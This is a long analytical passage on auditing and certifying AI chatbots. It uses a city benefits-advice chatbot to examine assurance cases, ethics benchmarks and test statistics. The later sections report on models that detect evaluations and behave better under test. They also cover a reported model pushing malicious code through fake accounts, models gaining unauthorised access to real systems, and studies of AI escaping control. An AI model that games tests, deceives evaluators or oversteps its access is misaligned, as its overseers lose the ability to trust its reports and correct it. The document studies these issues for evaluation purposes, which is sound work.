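The evaluation found a breach rate of 2%, but the team makes a much weaker claim because it knows the evaluation's limits. The advisers' check could have missed up to 13 breaches at 95% confidence, so there may have been 33 in the 1,000 conversations. The conversations are also 50 sets of 20 similar versions, so they provide only as much information as about 208 independent ones, on the assumptions used earlier. With 33 breaches, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 6.7%, which the team rounds up to 7%.

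If the vendor replaces the language model, the city withdraws the claim the same day, because the evidence came from a different system. The city can make the claim again after repeating the test. For the monthly check, the team gets residents' consent, resubmits their enquiries without the names and other signs, and compares the answers. If the true breach rate were 7%, fewer than one check in 20 would find 12 or more breaches. But if the rate had risen to 10%, about 70% of checks would still find fewer than 12, so the team should also combine the results from several months.

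The migrants' association can see at once that the claim doesn't cover enquiries in Somali. It can also object that 7% is far too high, or ask the advisers how they chose the 200 conversations.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An outsider's confidence in such a case depends on what they were allowed to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The paper is about safety and security, but confidence depends equally on access when the criteria are ethical.

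| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, safety cases, past decisions and staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
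| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The level describes how far people can rely on the auditor's conclusion, so a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company is careless. The wording of the conclusion should also reflect how much access the auditors had. In Brundage and colleagues' example for level 1, auditors report that they "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability in a three-week evaluation through the system's programming interface. At level 2, auditors could report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

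An assessor who can only send messages to the chatbot might not discover that the vendor's software strips the signature line before the message reaches the language model. An assessor with access to the logs could find this out in minutes and discard the test of names. More access still leaves some questions open, and some researchers argue that behavioural tests can't show that a system has no hidden aims.

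Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels, so a city checking one chatbot would need something much cheaper.

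### Test results without a verdict

Singapore's AI Verify toolkit gives companies no verdict on their AI systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in 2022 to help companies test their systems against 11 principles, including fairness, transparency and human oversight. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* page says that AI Verify "does not set ethical standards" and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from bias. The *AI Verify Primer* (2023), published by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up to develop the tools, says there is "no pass or fail".

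The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* currently has 106 process checks, six of them on fairness. A company can run the tests itself or hire an outsider, and it must support each "yes" on the process checks with documents. Software also tests conventional prediction models for fairness, explainability and robustness. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on language models, and the process checks have covered generative AI too since May 2025.

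AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is an example report on an invented company's model for predicting loan defaults. The company answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 checks then in use, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software slightly altered the input data. One error measure differed between the sexes by four percentage points for one of the model's two predictions and one point for the other. The report recommends no further action if the company considers such gaps negligible and acceptable.

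AI Verify's sample report is more informative than a badge, since a bank that wanted to buy the model could see that it was unreliable. But the company chooses the fairness measure and decides which gap is acceptable, and the report records that the company gave no reason for what it had left undone under two of the principles. An assurance case would have to supply those reasons. AI Verify is therefore best understood as a source of evidence for an assurance case, which someone still has to write.

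### Can people rely on an argument?

The most serious objection is that people can write an argument to reach the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, was lost in Afghanistan, although BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for it. Burr and Leslie quote the official review, which called that safety case "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Writing it had become a paperwork exercise. An ethical case would be even easier to slant, because the people writing it can choose the definition of fairness as well as the evidence.

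Burr and Leslie reply that a written argument makes gaps easier to find, and they blame the Nimrod failure partly on the culture of the organisation. But finding gaps still depends on readers with the time and the will to look for them, and nobody found the errors in the Nimrod safety case before the aircraft was lost. Burr and Leslie also concede that nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases make systems safer. The accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, and industries write the cases in very different ways, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate.

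The city's team could publish its claim and defeaters before running the test, so that it couldn't choose them to fit the result. It could also pay an outsider to attack the case, with enough access to repeat some of the work. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all aspects of a company's safety case and want them to be free to choose their own measures.

Most residents still won't be able to judge the argument. Porter and colleagues call assurance cases clear to observers without specialist knowledge, which is too optimistic for a case that depends on the correlation between similar test conversations. Burr and Leslie suggest adding a plain-language version to the technical one, which would tell residents what the claim covers but not whether the statistics are right. A better reply is that residents benefit when someone else checks the argument, such as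 a journalist, a welfare charity or a rival vendor. But they have to be interested enough to check, and they are more likely to examine a national benefits system than one city's chatbot.

Buyers and regulators also have to make yes-or-no decisions. The council must decide whether to launch the chatbot, and it still has to choose a pass mark, however long the argument it receives. Supporters can answer that regulators already make such decisions based on safety cases. The decision then belongs to a body that knows the local circumstances and has to answer for the consequences. Singapore divides the work this way. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026, each for specific kinds of test. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page warns that accreditation doesn't certify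 any AI system as safe, and that the organisation hiring the tester is responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

A limited, argued claim works for a buyer with expert staff. A small town choosing between eight vendors can't examine eight assurance cases, and will probably ask someone it trusts which of them are good enough. If that adviser is independent, publishes its requirements and formally attests that a vendor meets them, the town is relying on a certificate again. Burr and Leslie accept this when they suggest that certification schemes could supply trusted evidence for an assurance case. A certificate could also contain a limited, argued claim. Body X could issue one that prints the 7% claim on its front page, links to the argument, and expires when the vendor replaces the model.

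## Do current ethics tests measure what their names say?

Whether the city wants a certificate or a written argument, it needs test results, and the cheapest way to get them is to use an existing test. Researchers have published dozens, including ETHICS, MoralChoice and BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA). A vendor could run one overnight and quote the score in its bid. The score helps the city only if the test measures the quality it is named after. LaCroix and Luccioni would expect an "ethics" test to measure something else, while supporters of measurement would expect some tests to pass validation and others to fail.

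### The ETHICS dataset

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset to assess a language model's basic knowledge of ethics and common human values. Three of its parts are named after moral theories: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism, and virtue ethics (good character). In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) call ETHICS probably the most-cited dataset of its kind and argue that these parts don't test the theories they are named after.

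The deontology items test whether a model understands moral rules, the utilitarianism items test whether it can tell which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and the virtue ethics items test whether it can identify character traits. But a follower of any of these theories can care about rules, pleasure and character. Rule utilitarians, for example, also tell people to follow rules, but unlike deontologists, they choose the rules by their consequences. The items don't test how a model would choose a rule, so a model could answer all the deontology items correctly without reasoning like a deontologist.

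Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, then relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of the three parts. They disagreed with the original labels on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They also found that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context. Another problem they found was that 18% of the deontology items didn't test ethics, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible, such as a sink flying away.

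If the philosophers are right about the 19%, a model that always picked the more pleasant scenario would score only about 81%, and a model that scored 95% would be reproducing mistakes in the labels. But with 100 items, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 12% to 28%. Training in philosophy also gives no special authority on which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and the paper doesn't report how often its two authors agreed with each other.

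Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object to the dataset's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that knowledge of moral theory would encourage good behaviour, but Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin reply that people who act well may not do so by applying a theory. They cite a 2019 review of more than 1,200 psychology papers, which found that psychologists have had far more success in studying moral thinking than moral behaviour. The link between moral knowledge and good behaviour may still exist, but it lacks evidence. A good ETHICS score would therefore give the city some evidence that a chatbot can recognise a lie as wrong, but very little that it will avoid lying.

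A more careful test builder could fix wrong labels and missing context, so this critique supports the measurement view at least as much as the view that ethics can't be benchmarked. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin themselves suggest starting from a moral attitudes questionnaire that psychologists validated in several cultures.

### Answers that depend on the wording

Tests can also be flawed in how they present the options. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models Moral Machine scenarios and interpreted their choices as moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran this test on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and got almost the same results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed.

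The model chose largely by label, and the scenarios did not split outcomes evenly between the labels. When a scenario contrasted old people with young ones, Case 1 spared the old about three-quarters of the time. A model that habitually answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor old people.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and gave four models 16 versions of each prompt that differed in labels, order, punctuation or phrasing. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.61% of scenarios, and each of the other three did so in less than 1.3%.

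When the groups in a scenario differed in only one respect, Llama 3.1 70B's answers varied in an average of 16% of cases if the choice was between humans and pets, and 70% if it was between men and women. But a person who saw no reason to save men over women would also answer arbitrarily if forced to choose, and nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey preferred equal treatment when that was an option. It may therefore be a mistake to interpret a forced answer as a preference. The models also did well across different prompts when one option killed people and the other spared them. These results fit the view that ethics tests work for clear cases but fail for dilemmas.

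The four models are now old, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the answer word, its position and its label still affect frontier models' yes-or-no moral verdicts, by amounts that vary between models. The largest hidden component of this bias occurs where a balanced test appears to show the least bias, so presenting the options in both orders doesn't fully fix the problem.

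Stable answers wouldn't show that a test measures what its name says, either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) treats a verdict that changes with the order of the options as a failure of consistency, and a habit of siding with whoever tells the story as a failure of validity. For example, a chatbot that agreed with every resident's account of a dispute with the housing office would still pass repeated tests. The paper's main finding is that training models on their own moral arguments made them decisive but easily swayed.

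### What researchers usually test

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, AAAI 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and mid-2025. Of these, 66 (96%) used static datasets, whose items stay the same during the test, and 52 (75%) compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only 3 (4%) tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

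Static tests, including the city's 1,000 conversations, can be good tests. But developers may train later models on published items, and a static test can't show whether a model would have asked a useful question, because the model answers once and gets no reply. A chatbot that correctly guesses a resident's rent would score as well as one that asks.

Comparing verdicts with a reference standard is difficult when reasonable people disagree. Snoswell and colleagues point out that merging many people's judgements can even make the standard inconsistent. Suppose three markers agree that the chatbot should urge a tenant to report a landlord if and only if the harm is serious and the tenant feels safe. Ann thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks only that the harm is serious, and Cara thinks only that the tenant feels safe, so only Ann thinks the chatbot should urge a report. The majority view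 is then that the harm is serious, that the tenant feels safe, and that the chatbot should not urge a report, which contradicts the rule all three accept.

The 75% figure doesn't show how often this matters, because a reference standard is appropriate for questions with agreed answers. But 30 of the 69 papers surveyed have explicitly conflicting values, so at least 13 must have combined such conflicts with a reference standard. This supports LaCroix and Luccioni's complaint about answer keys, at least for a minority of the field.

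Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, and none checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, as the MOREBENCH team did when it penalised leaving the sick climber behind.

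The survey describes how researchers design tests, but it can't show how misleading the resulting scores are. One of its main complaints is that test writers usually point out the morally relevant facts to the model. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that all three of the survey's authors worked on, and they also build tests of the kind they recommend.

### When the important facts are buried

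Kilov and colleagues began with 12 short cases from four published sources. They gave six models, all from early 2025 or before, five tasks for each case: list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three cases each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on each task.

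The researchers analysed these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β. With the human answers set at zero, the chance that a language model wins a comparison against them is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β)).

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it would win about 58% of the time. On these published cases, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks.

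For the second experiment, the team took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12 as the new cases. The relevant facts now appeared among irrelevant details. The team also collected new answers from the public and from professional moral philosophers, and recruited 586 new judges. The table shows the significant results for identifying relevant features, converted into chances of beating the public's answers.

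| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

Claude and DeepSeek went from doing better than the public to doing worse, and GPT-4o and o1 no longer did better. The main weakness was in noticing which features mattered, though Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighing the features they had found. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini did better at spotting missing information.

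The same difference could arise in the city. A test conversation might open with "My working hours were cut last month. Can I claim housing support?" A real resident might write three paragraphs about a broken boiler and mention the lost hours in passing. A chatbot that answers the test question correctly could miss the lost hours in the longer message, even though they are the only fact relevant to housing support. The city's assurance case includes the claim that the test resembles residents' enquiries, so a critic can identify this risk and ask for evidence, which would be harder if a certificate reported only a score on published cases.

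The experiments don't establish why the models did worse. The new cases had less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and no model could have seen them in training. The baseline human answers also came from a different group, and most of the judges now lived in Britain instead of North America. Any of these changes may be responsible. Both experiments made the comparison harder for the models by setting their first attempts against only the best human answers. Each experiment had 12 cases, all about personal dilemmas, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that two plausible tests of the same ability gave opposite results for the same model.

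The philosophers' results raise a doubt about the test. Kilov and colleagues expected philosophers to outperform the public, but the philosophers did no better on any of the five tasks. Professional philosophers may have no special skill with everyday moral problems, or judges without philosophical training may have been unable to recognise that skill. In the second case, the test partly measures how convincing an answer sounds to the public. The judges agreed with each other only moderately. In the first experiment, an average of 72% chose the majority answer, while about a dozen people tossing coins would have produced an average majority of roughly 61%.

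### What benchmark builders report

Ethics tests are no more carelessly built than most tests in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how its builders defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose the items, and supported their conclusions.

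The builders defined the quality they were testing in 78.2% of the papers, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, about 36 of the 445, as often having contested targets such as "harmlessness". A test with a contested definition can still be valid. If a builder explains that "harmless" means refusing to help with crimes, a reader who wants it to include hurtful remarks can see that the test doesn't cover them. The lack of any definition in about a fifth of the papers is more serious, because nobody can check whether the test items match what the builders meant to measure.

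Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted generously, accepting some cases where the builders merely argued that their design better captured what users want. Fewer than a third compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, the evidence the city would need most.

Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, the city might pick a vendor whose chatbot had 20 breaches in 1,000 conversations over one whose chatbot had 26. Two equally good chatbots would show a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons, even if the conversations were independent.

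Bean and colleagues had a second person review 46 of the papers. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. They also reflect only what builders reported, and some builders may have done checks they left out of their papers. But a certifier who adopts a published benchmark can't assume that its builders validated it, as supporters of measurement have been saying. The review doesn't support the stronger claim that validation is impossible, since many builders did at least some of it.

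### Do tests with the same name agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they sorted by what the benchmarks' makers said they measured. Seventeen were about capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 were about safety in a broad sense, including bias, privacy and ethics. If the labels are right, two bias tests should rank the models in a similar order (convergent evidence), and a bias test should agree less with a reasoning test (discriminant evidence). The researchers looked for both.

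The team first removed eight benchmarks that couldn't rank the models reliably. In one, the prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models scored zero on all 52 questions, and those scores didn't reflect their ability to find a route.

Among the remaining 48 tests, capability tests with the same label mostly agreed, but safety tests often didn't. For bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. The ethics tests agreed more with capability tests than with each other.

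To check this at the level of individual questions, Desai and colleagues tried to predict which questions each model would get right, assuming either a single ability behind both tests in a pair or a separate ability for each. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For pairs of one ethics test and one capability test, assuming separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.012, the same as for pairs of capability tests. Statistically, the two ethics tests therefore looked like additional tests of general ability.

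This finding is less damning than it sounds because it covers only ETHICS and half of MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions. The team dropped the half with clear answers because the models' scores were too close together to rank them. In the ambiguous half, neither action is clearly right, and the score reflects which action a model tends to choose, so close agreement with the number of correct answers on ETHICS would be surprising. The close scores on the dropped half fit the earlier conclusion that tests of clear cases can catch bad systems but can't rank good ones.

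A model has to understand a situation to see what is wrong with it, so a link between ethics scores and general ability isn't a fault in itself. But if the vendor switches to a larger language model and the new model scores higher on ETHICS, the city might think that the chatbot has become more ethical when it has only become better at reading.

### What "bias" scores track

The results for bias bear most directly on the city's criterion. A typical BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests; the correlation was 0.15 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).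 BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a vendor could in good faith submit it as evidence of fairness when it mostly shows that the model reads carefully.

The design of a test also mattered more than the group it concerned. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions predicted its rank on BBQ's race questions better than its rank on another test of gender bias. Tests that used an AI judge tended to agree with each other whatever their subject. When Desai and colleagues compared the effects of sharing a judge-based format and sharing a label, only the shared format predicted that two tests would agree.

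The bias tests may be well made even though they agree only weakly. Some penalise any difference in how a model treats groups, while another rewards models for treating people differently when the context calls for it. A chatbot that ignored everything about the person asking could do well on the first kind and badly on the other. Doctors also use measures whose parts needn't correlate, such as the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines several separate signs. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat low correlations among safety tests as evidence of poor construction. They didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise correlations across the whole set. Their main results held for both older and newer models when they split the models at October 2024.

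Whichever explanation is right, a certificate for "low bias" could go to different vendors depending on which bias test the certifier chose. A written claim that names the test and describes the conduct it covers avoids that ambiguity, so these results favour the argued claim over a certificate with a broad title.

### Self-description and behaviour

Many ethics tests consist of asking a model what it values or what it would do. According to MINT Research, Nunes and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave fairly consistent answers to a questionnaire about abstract values and to another about concrete cases. But their answers about values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements about cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

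One possible explanation is that psychologists designed these questionnaires for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things that language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped the items into five traits, and the models' answers within each trait were highly consistent.

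Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses for the same traits, and three AI judges rated all of them. The table shows how closely the measures agreed across the 25 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
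| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low figures in the middle column, because Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite that noise. Guardedness gives the clearest evidence, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

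Validating one automated measure against another may also be misleading. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A team without human raters would have taken the first figure as good evidence that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

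The study shows that a model can describe itself very consistently and still be wrong about how it behaves. It doesn't prove that moral verdicts fail to predict moral conduct, because it covers only 25 models, some of them closely related, and its traits concern style and caution rather than morality. Models may also behave differently when answering a questionnaire than in an ordinary chat. The result still supports those who want claims to rest on observed behaviour, including supporters of measurement, and it counts against any certificate based on a model's own answers about its values. The city should therefore give no weight to a transcript in which the chatbot assures someone that it treats everybody equally.

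### Are narrow tests better?

One reply from supporters of existing tests is that a flawed test can still rank systems correctly. The old ImageNet photographs did, but researchers checked this by repeating the same task with new photographs. Desai and colleagues compared rankings across different tasks with the same label, and the rankings for safety often disagreed. A flawed test may still rank chatbots correctly on the task it contains, and the city can use that ranking if residents bring the chatbot a similar task. The city can't tell whether they do from the word "bias" in the test's title.

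The other reply is that tests of narrow criteria measure what they name better than tests of "morality" do. The best example is over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models' scores on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, matched their scores on other over-refusal tests far more closely than their scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The same AI judge scored all of the over-refusal tests in the analysis, which may have made the results more alike. But AI judges also scored most of the refusal tests, and models that did well on those tended to do badly on over-refusal, so the use of AI judges can't be the whole explanation.

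The bias tests did poorly even though equal treatment is also narrower than morality. A definition that picks out one observable act seems to help. Two people can usually agree on whether a chatbot refused a harmless question, whereas "bias" may refer to a stereotyped guess, an unequal prediction of income, or a failure to notice a difference that matters. The city's criterion is closer to over-refusal in this way, because its team defined worse advice by specific faults, such as a wrong deadline. That makes the criterion easier to validate, though the city would still have to do so.

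A narrow test used alone can also give the wrong system a better score. A chatbot that answers every question will get a perfect score on a test for over-refusal, even if it helps some people make fraudulent claims. Before relying on that score, the city would also need to know how often the chatbot refuses to help with such claims.

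## Does conduct in a test show conduct in use?

Suppose the city has validated its test, so the score measures how often the chatbot gives unequal advice in the test conversations. The council wants to know how often it will give unequal advice to next year's residents. More test conversations reduce the uncertainty from chance, and retesting can catch much of what changes after launch, but neither helps if the chatbot behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

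### How much a clean test proves

The best result a vendor can hope for is a test without a single violation. Let *p* be the true violation rate. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

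*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

For 1,000 clean conversations, this gives the 0.3% limit mentioned earlier. A service that handles a million conversations a day could be within that limit and still have about 3,000 violations daily. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

By the same formula, the evaluators need about 3 million clean conversations, or 75 years of the city's enquiries, to support the stronger claim that the rate is at most one in a million. If they find one violation, they need about 4.7 million conversations in total.

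| Claimed maximum rate | Violations a day in a million conversations | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system with this rate gets through 1,000 trials cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3 million | 99.9% |

These figures assume independent trials and a perfect judge. On the earlier assumptions, the city's 1,000 overlapping conversations give only about as much information as 208 independent ones, so a clean result would only put the rate below about 1.4%. In a test of 3 million conversations, an AI judge that wrongly flags 3% of sound ones would raise about 90,000 false alarms, and people would have to check them before anyone could call the test clean.

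Testers who look for failures can sometimes find a very rare one in an afternoon. This is the better way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use, because the testers chose difficult conversations. If they find nothing, how much that shows depends on how good they are at finding failures.

Whether anyone needs a one-in-a-million claim depends on the harm. Nobody needs one for a curt tone, but 3,000 violations a day would be intolerable if they could kill people. In that case, the evidence has to come partly from how engineers built the system. If ordinary software copies the appeal deadline from a table into every answer, inspecting that software can support the claim about deadlines better than a few thousand extra conversations. Engineers have no comparable component to inspect for "equally good advice".

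### The questions in the test and questions like them

Evaluators often quote one accuracy figure without saying what it estimates. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions from which the benchmark's questions are treated as a sample.

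The distinction matters most when evaluators repeat a test. Suppose the city's team runs each of its 1,000 conversations ten times, and 2% of the 10,000 runs contain a breach. One chatbot might breach the criterion in the same 20 conversations every time. Another might have a 2% chance of a breach on each run, whatever the subject.

For the chatbot with 20 consistent failures, the team knows the breach rate on this benchmark almost exactly. But it has still seen only 1,000 different conversations, so if these are an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval for similar conversations remains about 1.2% to 3.1%, however often the team repeats them. For the chatbot that fails at random, each run is as informative as a new conversation, and the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. In symbols, if *pᵢ* is the chance of a breach in conversation *i*, and the team runs *n* conversations *K*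 times each, the variance of the estimated generalised rate is

Var(*pᵢ*) / *n* + E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] / (*nK*).

Extra runs shrink only the second term.

NIST analysed results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and noted that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A city that picked the higher scorer of such a pair would be relying on which questions happened to be in the test. NIST recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which can narrow the intervals but requires further assumptions. This method also distinguishes questions that an AI model consistently fails from those it answers inconsistently. On two reasoning tasks where a group of models averaged roughly 83%, they answered individual questions more consistently on one task than on the other.

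Generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If the team wrote every test conversation in tidy paragraphs, the result applies only to conversations written that way. In Kane's chain of inferences, generalisation is the step from the test conversations to similar ones. Extrapolation to what residents actually type needs separate evidence.

### When the users or the system change

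A chatbot's violation rate can rise without any change to the chatbot. Suppose a council's chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of conversations with fluent English speakers and 21% of conversations with people who have limited English. If 5% of its users have limited English, the overall rate is 2%. The council then closes its advice desk, and the people who relied on the desk turn to the chatbot. The share of users with limited English rises to 30%, which raises the overall rate to 7%. An evaluation team could have predicted this increase if it had reported the two rates separately, but not from the total alone.

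Vendors also change what surrounds the language model. A new instruction to keep answers under 80 words might lead the chatbot to leave out a second entitlement. If the vendor lets the chatbot submit forms, a mistake can result in a wrong application as well as a wrong sentence, and a test that marks only the text won't catch it. When the vendor replaces the model itself, the old score describes a system residents no longer use, even if the certificate is valid for several more years.

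Retesting after each change is the obvious remedy, but a test of modest size can miss a serious decline. If the breach rate doubled from 2% to 4%, two independent tests of 1,000 conversations each would show a statistically significant difference only about three-quarters of the time. The team could detect smaller changes by reusing the same conversations, but a vendor that has seen them may tune its chatbot to them.

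The most dangerous kinds of conduct may be impossible to test safely under realistic conditions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and gave results that would hold outside the experiment. No study rated highly on the last criterion. The researchers suspect that for some properties no study could do so responsibly, because a model tested realistically on whether it can escape human control might actually escape.

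Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations. They stress that this rating isn't a probability. The evidence also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it was at least a generation old when they published. A city can avoid artificial conditions by running a pilot, but the results will still be out of date if its vendor updates the chatbot faster than the team can test it.

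### When the system recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, but gives residents unequal advice in 5% of all other conversations. Its breach rate will be 0.5% in the test and 5% in use. A larger test would only measure the 0.5% more precisely.

Models can tell tests from real use at least some of the time. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models from several developers distinguished test settings from real ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the problem as unresolved. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its safety argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

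How much test results change when models detect that they are being evaluated is in dispute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation. Better scores would mean a safer system if training explains them, but may not mean any improvement in use if detection does. A city council has little chance of working out which explanation is right from a vendor's score, since two expert organisations with access to the models can't agree.

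Some evidence points the other way. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's wider knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", because the strongest study they reviewed found evidence against it and the others couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised text. But that rating changed more than any other with how strictly they scored the studies, and the models studied were older than those in the dispute over Mythos 5.

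A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid in ordinary use. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, so their conduct may have been better or worse than what a customer would see.

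### A theorem about indistinguishable systems

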